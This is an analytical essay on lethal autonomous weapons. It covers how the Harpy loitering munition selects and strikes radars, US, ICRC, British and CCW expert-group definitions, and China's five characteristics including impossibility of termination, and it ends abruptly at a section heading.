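# Lethal autonomous weapons: their definition, the claim of a third revolution in warfare, and attacks that cannot be halted

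## How a weapon finds and attacks a target by itself

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. Identifying means recognising an object as a possible target, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means applying force to it. Governments dispute the exact wording of the LAWS definition. People still program the weapon and then launch it or switch it on, but they do not choose the particular radar, ship or vehicle it will hit.

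The standard example is the Harpy, an explosive drone that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air defence radars. It is a loitering munition, which means it circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) says Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had suppressed air defences with radar-homing missiles and decoy drones. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls the Harpy "fully autonomous". The US Congressional Research Service lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers.

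### From launch to dive

The steps of an attack are to search for targets, detect them, identify them, select one, engage it and assess the result. Lists of these steps differ in length and naming, but the order is much the same in all of them. A person or a machine can carry out each step, and with most modern weapons, people do some steps and machines do others.

According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a crew plans the Harpy's mission in a ground control station, programs each drone with waypoints and a patrol area, and tests its seeker (the sensor that finds and follows the target) against a radar simulator. A rocket then launches the drone from a canister on a truck. Each truck carries 18 launchers, so a battery of three trucks can launch 54 drones at once. The launch is the activation, the human act that starts the search, and nobody steers the drone afterwards.

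The Harpy then searches for targets by flying along its waypoints while its seeker scans for radar signals ahead and to the sides. With a remotely piloted drone, a person would search by watching a video feed.

Detection means noticing that something is there, and it can be very simple. SIPRI gives the example of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone whose sensor can only tell water from anything that is not water. The Harpy's targets, air defence radars, are easier to detect than most because a radar has to transmit a signal to work. When a crew turns its radar on, the Harpy's seeker picks up that signal.

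The drone's software identifies the radar by comparing its signal with a stored library of hostile emitters. According to SIPRI, target recognition software has worked this way since the 1970s, checking whether a signature matches a template. Other weapons recognise tanks by shape and height, or submarines by sound. A human analyst with the same contact on a screen could also consider questions the library does not cover, such as where the radar stands, who lives next to it, and whether it makes sense for an enemy radar to be there.

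If several radars are transmitting, the Harpy ranks them and chooses the one with the highest priority. People wrote all the ranking rules before launch, but no person reviews the choice, so the machine selects the target in this step.

The Harpy drone attacks by diving almost vertically, homing on the radar's signal and detonating just above the antenna. If the radar goes silent before the strike, the drone can break off and resume circling. The radar's crew can therefore interrupt the attack by switching the radar off, but the crew that launched the drone has no similar way to stop it.

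The Harpy blows itself up when it attacks, so another aircraft, a satellite or a person on the ground has to assess the result. If no radar transmits during the mission, the drone destroys itself over a designated area.

### Activation, choice and strike

Activation, the choice of a target, and the strike are separate events in this sequence. In a Harpy attack they happen in that order, and hours can pass between activation and the choice of a target. IAI advertises that crews can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location. There may be no target at launch, only an area where one might appear.

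A human chooses the target of a fire-and-forget missile before launch, and the missile then homes on it without further guidance. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the Harpy with the American HARM, a missile that also homes on radars. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 500/185, or about 2.7 hours. The HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes.

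They argue that flight time determines whether a person must choose the specific target. Both weapons sense a radar signal and follow it down, and the software in a loitering munition need not be more sophisticated than the software in a homing missile. But a missile that opens its seeker with nothing in view soon runs out of fuel and falls, so it is only worth firing at a radar that somebody has already found. The Harpy can fly long enough to search for a radar, so whoever launches it chooses only a class of target and an area.

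The first homing weapon, Germany's *Zaunkönig* torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and only then switched on the two underwater microphones that steered it towards the noise of a propeller. Submarine crews aimed it at a ship they had already found, rather than firing it into the open sea and hoping one would come along, and the microphones corrected their aim.

A long flight does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Some cruise missiles fly for hours to a building that a planner chose in advance, though the planner's knowledge of who is in or near it may be badly out of date by the time the missile arrives. The Harpy selects the radar it attacks, and nobody considers that individual radar at any stage. The time between selection and strike is little longer than the dive.

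### Three arrangements of human involvement

Much of the literature sorts weapons by the role a person plays in choosing the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the terms the US Department of Defense uses.

With a "human in the loop", or "semi-autonomous" weapon in the Department's terms, a person selects the target or approves each strike. Fire-and-forget missiles fall into this category because a person makes that decision before launch. The phrase "human in the loop" can suggest closer contact with the target than the person has. Scharre and Horowitz explain that in air combat beyond visual range, the pilot cannot see the other aircraft. A computer supplies radar data, and the pilot weighs altitude, speed and the signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, then fires a missile that may be impossible to call back. A person has still decided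 that this aircraft, or this group of aircraft, should be attacked.

A "human on the loop" weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a human supervisor watches and can intervene. Navies and armies use such weapons mostly to defend against incoming missiles and rockets, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The American Aegis and Patriot systems and the Dutch Goalkeeper can all work this way. Operators set the criteria in advance, switch on the autonomous mode and monitor it. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them. They conceded that a supervisor may be too slow to prevent a particular mistaken shot, but can still shut the system down before it makes more. The supervisors sit on the same ship or base as the weapon and can disable it by hand if the software fails.

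In the last arrangement, the human plays no part after activation, and writers describe the human as "out of the loop". The original Harpy works this way. Such weapons were rare when researchers last counted them carefully. Scharre and Horowitz found no other operational loitering munition that selected its own targets, and two years later SIPRI found four, all Israeli. SIPRI's wider dataset contained 154 military systems that automated some part of targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised a human, who made the decision. Another 49 could engage without a human's direct involvement, though most of these were defensive systems under supervision. The rest were unarmed or could not be classified from public sources. These figures are almost a decade old. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists' reports that drones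 able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale.

Some weapons can attack with or without an operator's supervision. The Harop and the Harpy NG, both successors to the Harpy, have a fully autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator follows the attack and can abort it until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan's forces hit six Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016, reportedly in the supervised mode, though observers on the ground could not have told which mode was in use. The crew sets the mode for each mission, so inspecting the airframe alone would not reveal it.

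### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Automation is the broad term for a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. Cars automate braking and airliners automate much of a flight, but neither raises the questions that surround LAWS. Autonomy is harder to define because engineers and policy writers mean different things by it.

One usage classifies machines by their complexity. An "automatic" device gives a simple mechanical response, an "automated" one follows a more elaborate set of rules, and an "autonomous" one behaves in ways nobody could work out from its code. A landmine is at the simple end of this scale. In SIPRI's illustration, its whole decision procedure is a single if-then rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilogrammes, detonate. The Harpy is slightly more complex because it has a signal library and a ranking, but by this standard it is still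 an automated weapon. SIPRI reports an open debate over whether target recognition software of this type should be called autonomous.

The other usage concerns the machine's relation to its operator, and the Harpy clearly qualifies as autonomous in this sense. Arguments about LAWS mostly use this second meaning, as do the US definitions, which the Congressional Research Service describes as based on the operator's role, not the weapon's technical sophistication. Scharre and Horowitz add that calling a machine autonomous is not very informative unless one names the task. A mine raises concerns that a toaster does not, although both run on simple switches without supervision.

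An autonomous weapon therefore "need not be very intelligent", as the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper, told diplomats in Geneva (CNAS, 2015). It gave the analogy of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess on its own without being aware of doing so.

In a machine-learning system, the software derives its recognition rules from large numbers of examples, such as pictures of tanks and lorries, instead of having programmers write them. This can extend the range of things a weapon recognises well beyond radars, which emit signals, to objects that emit none and sit in a cluttered landscape. It also makes errors harder to foresee. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a lion so slightly that no human eye could see the change, and an image classifier labelled it a library. In 2017 SIPRI wrote that such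 concerns had confined machine learning in target recognition to research, which is no longer the case. Machine learning is still distinct from autonomy. A drone with a trained neural network is not an autonomous weapon if a person approves every strike, and the Harpy is an autonomous weapon that uses no machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the US military is not publicly known to run any large general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon.

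### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what armed forces may attack. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

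Template matching meets only a small part of what the laws of war require. SIPRI observes that a weapon that attacks only hostile radars applies distinction in a crude way. The systems in its survey could not tell whether civilians were near the target, which someone must know to apply the rules on proportionality and precautions. The only one known to recognise surrender was a retired South Korean sentry robot, which detected raised arms. Humans therefore have to make these judgements before activation, for a whole area and a whole period of flight instead of for one target at one moment. This is much easier for a few hours over open sea than for a few hours over a town.

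Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the group's history. Every party is a member, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. Since 2024 the group's task has been to draft elements of a possible instrument, while leaving open whether it would be a binding treaty or something weaker.

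Both the CCW and the GGE decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The GGE did adopt a final report in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and in November the parties agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules. Because of the consensus rule, the wording of anything the group agrees on has to be acceptable both to the states that want a ban and to the states that are building the weapons.

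## How lethal autonomous weapons are defined

The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 4 September, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted something close to one in paragraph 25 of its final report. The Group's Chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization", which commits governments to less than a definition would. During three years of drafting, the Group discussed questions that older definitions, especially the American one, had already answered in different ways.

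### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition of Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023.

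In the American definition, "once activated" refers to the human act at the start. "Further" implies that people have already done a good deal by then, such as loading a Harpy's signal library. The glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement, so the definition has no separate verb for identifying. An "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the 2012 edition as using the phrase "human operators", and the 2023 edition drops "human" with no visible effect.

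The Pentagon still counts a weapon as autonomous if a human supervisor can override it, so it classes a missile defence system with a human on the loop as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

Semi-autonomous weapons are a related category. Their users intend them to engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These weapons may still track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and home in by themselves. A specific target group is a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

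Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends partly on how people use it. Some homing missiles turn on their seekers only after launch, and these count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. The same missile fired into a crowded strait without such tactics would not count as semi-autonomous.

The two definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets itself fits both definitions if its users always make the selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril. They can reportedly run a whole mission,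 but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement.

The directive bans no weapon outright, but a weapon's classification affects whether it needs senior approval. An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

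The directive is less clear about how long, and over how large an area, a target group that a person selected remains the same group. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The article presents it as only an inference that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a group, but the glossary explicitly rules out such a group.

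A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December, the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest that the Pentagon has published.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This description is loose and hard to reconcile with the directive's glossary, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator to pick its targets. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which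 they can do before launch.

### The ICRC and British definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop IHL, has used a broader definition since 2016. It covers any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them. In a 2021 position paper, the ICRC put more weight on what the user does not know. Once activated, the weapon strikes when its sensors register something that matches a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where it will strike.

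This definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is or what it was designed to do. Read literally, it covers landmines, whose target profile is a weight, while the Pentagon explicitly excludes mines. The ICRC could define autonomous weapons this broadly because it did not propose to ban all of them. It recommended prohibiting those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

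The British Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and again in 2017, required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action based on that understanding. The Harpy fails this test because it matches signals against a library and does not understand intent. Every other weapon of the time also failed, so the Ministry could state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence objected that the definition differed from those of most other governments and recommended aligning it with them.

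The committee had a good point, because a definition that no existing machine meets regulates nothing. It also lets a government promise never to build autonomous weapons while building weapons that others would call autonomous. The British test has also become harder to apply. Just Security reports that Scale AI describes a coming "agentic warfare", in which AI agents "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Such software works from a general instruction, and a government that kept the British test would have to argue about whether the software understands that instruction, which no weapons inspector could settle.

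The same problem affects factual claims about who has autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that is given a goal, plans its own route and chooses how to strike. It later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements can both be true only if the paper uses "autonomous" in two different senses.

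### Paragraph 25

The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. The disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will lists six full or partial versions from between November 2024 and September 2025 in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The adopted paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The last phrase still allows people to program and launch the weapon, much as "further intervention" does in the American directive.

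Three subparagraphs qualify this opening sentence. Subparagraph (a) deals with how much of the targeting people have done in advance, and (b) with uses that kill nobody. Subparagraph (c) leaves governments free to reach other understandings later. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), shows how much the opening sentence changed in its last nine months.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted text, September 2026 |
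|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | a combination "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Loss of life | only in a subparagraph | in the opening sentence as well |
| The absent human | "a human operator" | "a human being operating the system" |

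### Capability and purpose

Several governments wanted the paragraph to depend on a weapon's purpose. One proposal would have covered only systems *designed to* identify, select and engage targets. Ireland called this another loophole in the debate of 31 August, according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The next day Israel asked for "components that operate together *to* identify, select and engage", arguing that "to" ties the components more clearly to those functions. Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa backed a British proposal to keep the word "can".

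The side that favoured a definition based on capability won. Before the adoption, the Chair read a set of understandings into the record, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. The words "is capable of", he said, "govern the whole of what follows". Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The Group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

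A manufacturer cannot remove a drone from this category by describing it as a reconnaissance aircraft that carries a warhead, nor can an army do so by instructing its operators to approve every strike. By this measure, the Altius fits the definition in the opening sentence if it really can run the whole mission, however Anduril's customers use it.

Defining these weapons by capability would require inspectors to judge what their software could do. That is a drawback, because outsiders can observe how an army uses a drone more easily than they can learn what it would do with a setting changed. A software update could also bring a weapon into the category overnight with no visible difference.

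### Identifying, selecting and engaging

The word "identify" was removed from the draft at one stage and later restored. The dispute over it seems trivial, since a weapon that chooses between objects has to recognise them first. In the American directive, selecting a target already means identifying it for engagement, and the ICRC's definition also treats identifying as part of selecting, so the extra verb adds nothing under either definition.

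Restoring "identify" could matter because paragraph 25 joins the three verbs with "and", so a system has to be capable of all three. Suppose analysts mark forty vehicles in satellite pictures as enemy launchers, and a weapon then decides which of them to destroy. The weapon selects and engages the targets, but people identified them. If the weapon cannot recognise launchers by itself, a government could argue that it falls outside the paragraph. The government could not argue this if the text said only "select and engage". Restoring "identify" therefore narrowed the text slightly, though probably for few real weapons, because almost any weapon that searches an area also has to recognise what it finds there.

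### Networks of sensors and weapons

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" has drawn the sharpest published criticism, from the international lawyer Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2026), on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. On his reading, functional integration meant that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery, for example, needs its launcher. It may use data from a military weather station but can fire without them, so the station was not part of the system.

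The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may process the data, and a weapon somewhere else may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, and Sari concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system. He adds that the word "capable", read literally, could cover single sensors merely because they might contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to check whether any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. On that reading, this duty might extend to equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doubts that this breadth was deliberate, though he does not call it a flaw in itself.

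The Chair had already addressed this on 31 August, when he told delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently.

The delegates' statements give Sari's doubt some support. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel welcomes the change because "functionally integrated" had been ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa welcomes it because the new words take in functions that a weapon performs together with "a broader set of systems and capabilities". The two governments therefore understood the new phrase differently, Israel as narrowing the definition and South Africa as extending it.

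Sari's point about single sensors is weaker, because the adopted sentence requires the combination to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, which a radar station alone cannot do. The problem of the combination's shifting membership is harder to dismiss. A legal reviewer who examines a new drone in peacetime needs to know what it will connect to in war, and the paragraph contains no rule for deciding that.

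### Targets that people have fixed in advance

Subparagraph (a) distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a fire-and-forget missile, and delegates disputed it until the last week. A weapon can still count as autonomous if people describe its targets in advance, for example by programming the signatures of certain radars. Otherwise the definition would exclude the Harpy and nearly every other weapon that anyone has called autonomous. But a system is excluded if the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

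The definition then depends on what counts as a specific group. Norway gave the clearest examples on 1 September. A vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group because its members are together in space and time, even though nobody has singled out each tank. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, so a weapon sent after all three would remain in the category.

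The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that people would then have to determine each member, whereas a specific group might let the machine pick individual targets within a wider category. The Chair kept his own word order but addressed this concern in his statement of 4 September, explaining that the expression refers to a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. Setting a category within which the system itself decides what to attack does not exclude the system from the paragraph.

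His example is almost the same as the one the Pentagon's directive gives for a specific target group, "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and a class of targets fails both tests. The GGE's line between LAWS and other weapons is therefore close to the American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the problem of the scattered formation, raised in Just Security, applies to both.

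Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland saw a version of that problem. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of the target "degrades over time" as the system operates longer and travels further. A convoy that was purely military at launch may have refugees in it three hours later. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the engagement.

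Most delegations saw some merit in this but disagreed on the wording. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore objected that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, since the weather may change and the enemy may move, and proposed that planners take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. Israel wanted no such condition, arguing that a person who has determined the target has already made the critical judgment, whenever the strike occurs.

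China, whose own criteria would cover far fewer weapons, also objected that the definition would include many non-autonomous weapons if the exclusion required people to fix the moment a weapon goes off. Since the First World War, armies have used weapons that the victim sets off, and no operator can know in advance when that will happen.

The Irish argument is stronger for weapons with long flight times. It matters who picked the target because a person can consider what surrounds it, and that judgment becomes less useful as the scene changes. Israel's position works well for a missile that flies for four minutes, but the understanding that the Chair recorded concerns who determined the group and sets no limit on how long ago they did so.

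The paragraph's opening sentence classifies a system by what it *can* do, but the exclusion depends on what the personnel *did* in a given attack. The same loitering munition therefore seems to be excluded when it is sent against one identified warship and covered the next day, when its crew launches it to search an area. A soldier about to launch can apply such a rule, but an official deciding whether to buy the weapon or license its export cannot yet know which kind of attack it will make.

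### Whether "lethal" belongs in the definition

The word "lethal" comes from the GGE's mandate, and many governments have never liked it. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, critics argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon's use, not a characteristic of the weapon, and that autonomous weapons also injure people and destroy property. Panama repeated a year later that the word has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects. Belgium said that accepting the word at all had been a major concession.

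Greece called lethality a crucial element. South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention "lethal force" or "causing death to a person", because the mandate concerned lethal weapons in the plain meaning of the word. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure or disable. Switzerland suggested using only "force" as a compromise, which Canada, Norway and Belgium were willing to accept.

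Under the Group's definition, a system must be able to kill, but it need not have killed anyone or have people as its targets. Read alone, the phrase that the Group finally adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", would seem to favour the Greek side. It would also be an odd rule, because whether a Harpy's strike on a radar kills anyone may depend on whether a technician is there at the time. But subparagraph (b) keeps a system in the category even when its users employ it without loss of life, and the Chair recorded that "is capable of" governs the manner of engagement.

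On this reading, the word "lethal" excludes few weapons, because almost any weapon with an explosive warhead can kill whoever stands beside its target. It excludes only systems that cannot kill at all, such as one that only jams radios, and perhaps some of the cyber and disabling weapons that Belgium had in mind.

The legal case against the word "lethal" is stronger than the case for it. None of the IHL rules that make autonomous weapons contentious applies only to deaths, and a machine that wrongly picks out and blinds a civilian raises the same objection as one that kills. The American directive does not rely on the word and expressly covers both lethal and non-lethal force. The argument for keeping it is diplomatic, since the mandate contains the word and a text without it might not have gained consensus. Keeping it does little harm as long as governments accept the Chair's reading. An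 earlier version of the draft stated that lethal "refers to the capacity to cause death to a person", and keeping that sentence would have been safer than relying so heavily on the Chair's statement.

### What the adopting governments agreed to

Consensus on paragraph 25 did not give it legal force. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. Türkiye regards the characterization as descriptive and open to later revision, as subparagraph (c) allows. It reads "must" in the report as restating duties that each state already has, and it noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In its view, the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control. It also opposes using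 the Group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

Other delegations had fewer reservations about the wording but expected no more of it. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations on an instrument had begun. Bangladesh said it was not seeking perfection and wanted those negotiations to start early. This may be why governments accepted phrases that they understood differently. Sari expects the unresolved questions to come back in any future negotiation. One of them could arise over "operating together", the phrase at issue in the exchange between Israel and South Africa.

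### Broad and narrow definitions

Germany told the Group that the characterization should be "broader rather than too narrow", and Panama warned against reducing its scope because the later provisions depend on it. The main argument for breadth is that a weapon outside the definition escapes every rule in the instrument, including uncontroversial ones about testing or training. Narrow definitions are also easier to evade, since a manufacturer can adjust a design, or only its description, until it no longer meets one of the criteria.

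The case for a narrow definition starts with weapons that have been in service for decades, such as homing torpedoes and shipboard guns that shoot down missiles. At least in some modes, these weapons work without a person choosing each target, and few people want to ban them. A government that relies on them to protect its sailors will not accept a text that seems to ban them, and under the consensus rule its objection alone can block the text.

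The strength of this objection depends on which rules apply to weapons that meet the definition. If the instrument banned every LAWS, a broad definition would leave ships undefended against missile attack. If it attached different duties to different weapons, the same definition would restrict their navies little. The ICRC's proposal and the American directive both take this second approach. Under the directive, a supervised missile defence is an autonomous weapon but needs no senior review. The definition only determines which weapons are considered for regulation. A narrow definition also matters less than either side tends to suggest because, as Denmark noted, IHL applies to a weapon whether or not paragraph 25 covers it.

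A definition can also be too broad, and American proposals to widen the directive come close to that. CSIS wants the term to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". This is sensible up to a point. If a command program chooses the targets and the drones only fly to them, a definition that covers only the drones leaves out the software that makes the choice. Paragraph 25 may already cover such software through the words "operating together", so CSIS is recommending a result that Sari worries could happen by accident.

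But CSIS says that any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction" would then be covered. That is a different test, since even a program that schedules aircraft maintenance can lead to a kill. In Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. There may be good reasons to regulate planning tools, since an officer who hurriedly approves a machine's list of targets has not done much selecting. Still, a tool that ranks targets for an officer to approve does not engage anything, and rules written for weapons that strike by themselves would fit it poorly.

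## China's five characteristics

Under the American directive and paragraph 25, a weapon can count as autonomous whether or not anyone can stop it after activation. China, by contrast, has proposed a list of five characteristics that includes irreversible operation, meaning that the people who activated the weapon can no longer stop or recall it.

Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the first two position papers China gave to the GGE. In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on LAWS, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. In April 2018 it dropped that support and set out the five characteristics. A few days later its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using, but not on developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day the Chinese air force released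 details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

In 2018, China used the five characteristics to describe all LAWS, so a weapon that lacked even one of them was not a LAWS. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. Other autonomous weapons could be "acceptable", and China would regulate them.

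### What each characteristic describes

China's list mixes weapons, ways of using them, and faults. A treaty can ban the first two, but it cannot usefully ban faults because nobody builds them on purpose. It can require precautions against them.

Lethality means a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it. It is a property of the weapon that an inspector can check by looking at the warhead, but it excludes very little. China nevertheless wants the word kept, as Reaching Critical Will recorded in September 2025. China argued in 2022 that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons.

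Autonomy means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". China divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and human involvement in any of these stages seems to be enough to exclude a weapon, because the definition covers the "entire" process. The task has to begin at activation. If it began with planning, no weapon would be autonomous, because people program and launch all of them. A drone with both supervised and unsupervised modes is autonomous in this sense only when its crew uses the unsupervised mode.

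Indiscriminate killing means that the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is an extreme standard for how a weapon behaves. A machine that attacks anyone carrying a long thin object would kill shepherds along with riflemen. But it would still distinguish between targets, though very badly, so a government could argue that it does not kill regardless of target. IHL already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, whatever their degree of autonomy.

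Evolution means that the device learns by itself through interaction with its environment and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations". The learning has to happen in use, so a neural network that engineers trained in a laboratory and then froze does not evolve in this sense, even if it makes mistakes nobody foresaw. The learning also has to surprise people, which makes evolution closer to a fault than to a design feature. China does not specify whose expectations count, and a programmer's may differ greatly from a platoon commander's. Evolution is also hard to test for, because once a trial has revealed a new ability, people expect it. China conceded part of this difficulty in 2022 by encouraging "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

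The remaining characteristic, impossibility of termination, can result from a weapon's design, its use or a malfunction. A designer may leave out the radio receiver, a crew may choose a mode in which the drone does not respond to it, or the receiver may break. China's wording does not separate these cases, so a drone built without the characteristic could acquire it during a flight.

### Terminating the device or the operation

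As quoted by Kania, the 2018 paper defines impossibility of termination to mean that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". In 2022 China wrote "the operation" instead of "the device" without giving a reason. The change may only reflect a translator's choice, since China (2022) labelled the July version of the paper an unofficial translation. Even so, some weapons would meet one definition but not the other.

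Terminating a device means shutting it down or destroying it, while terminating an operation means ending what the device is doing. Suppose a drone's crew can make it break off its attack and circle, but nobody can switch it off until it lands. The drone arguably has the characteristic under the 2018 wording, because its crew cannot terminate the device, but it does not under the 2022 wording, because the crew can end the attack.

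With a swarm, the results can be the other way round. Suppose operators can destroy any drone in a swarm by radio, one at a time, but the remaining drones take over its targets and finish the attack before the operators can destroy them all. The operators can terminate each device but not the operation. The newer wording is better here because people in the target area care whether the attack ends.

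Neither version specifies who must be unable to terminate the weapon. An enemy can shoot down a drone, and every drone eventually runs out of fuel. If these counted as termination, no drone would be impossible to terminate, so the phrase only makes sense if it means that the people who activated the weapon cannot terminate it.

China did not state how long termination must remain possible. A munition might accept an abort command only during the first ten minutes of a three-hour flight. Read literally, "no way to terminate" would not describe this weapon, because its operators could stop it during those ten minutes. They would still be unable to stop it for the rest of the flight, including the strike.

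### One off switch is enough

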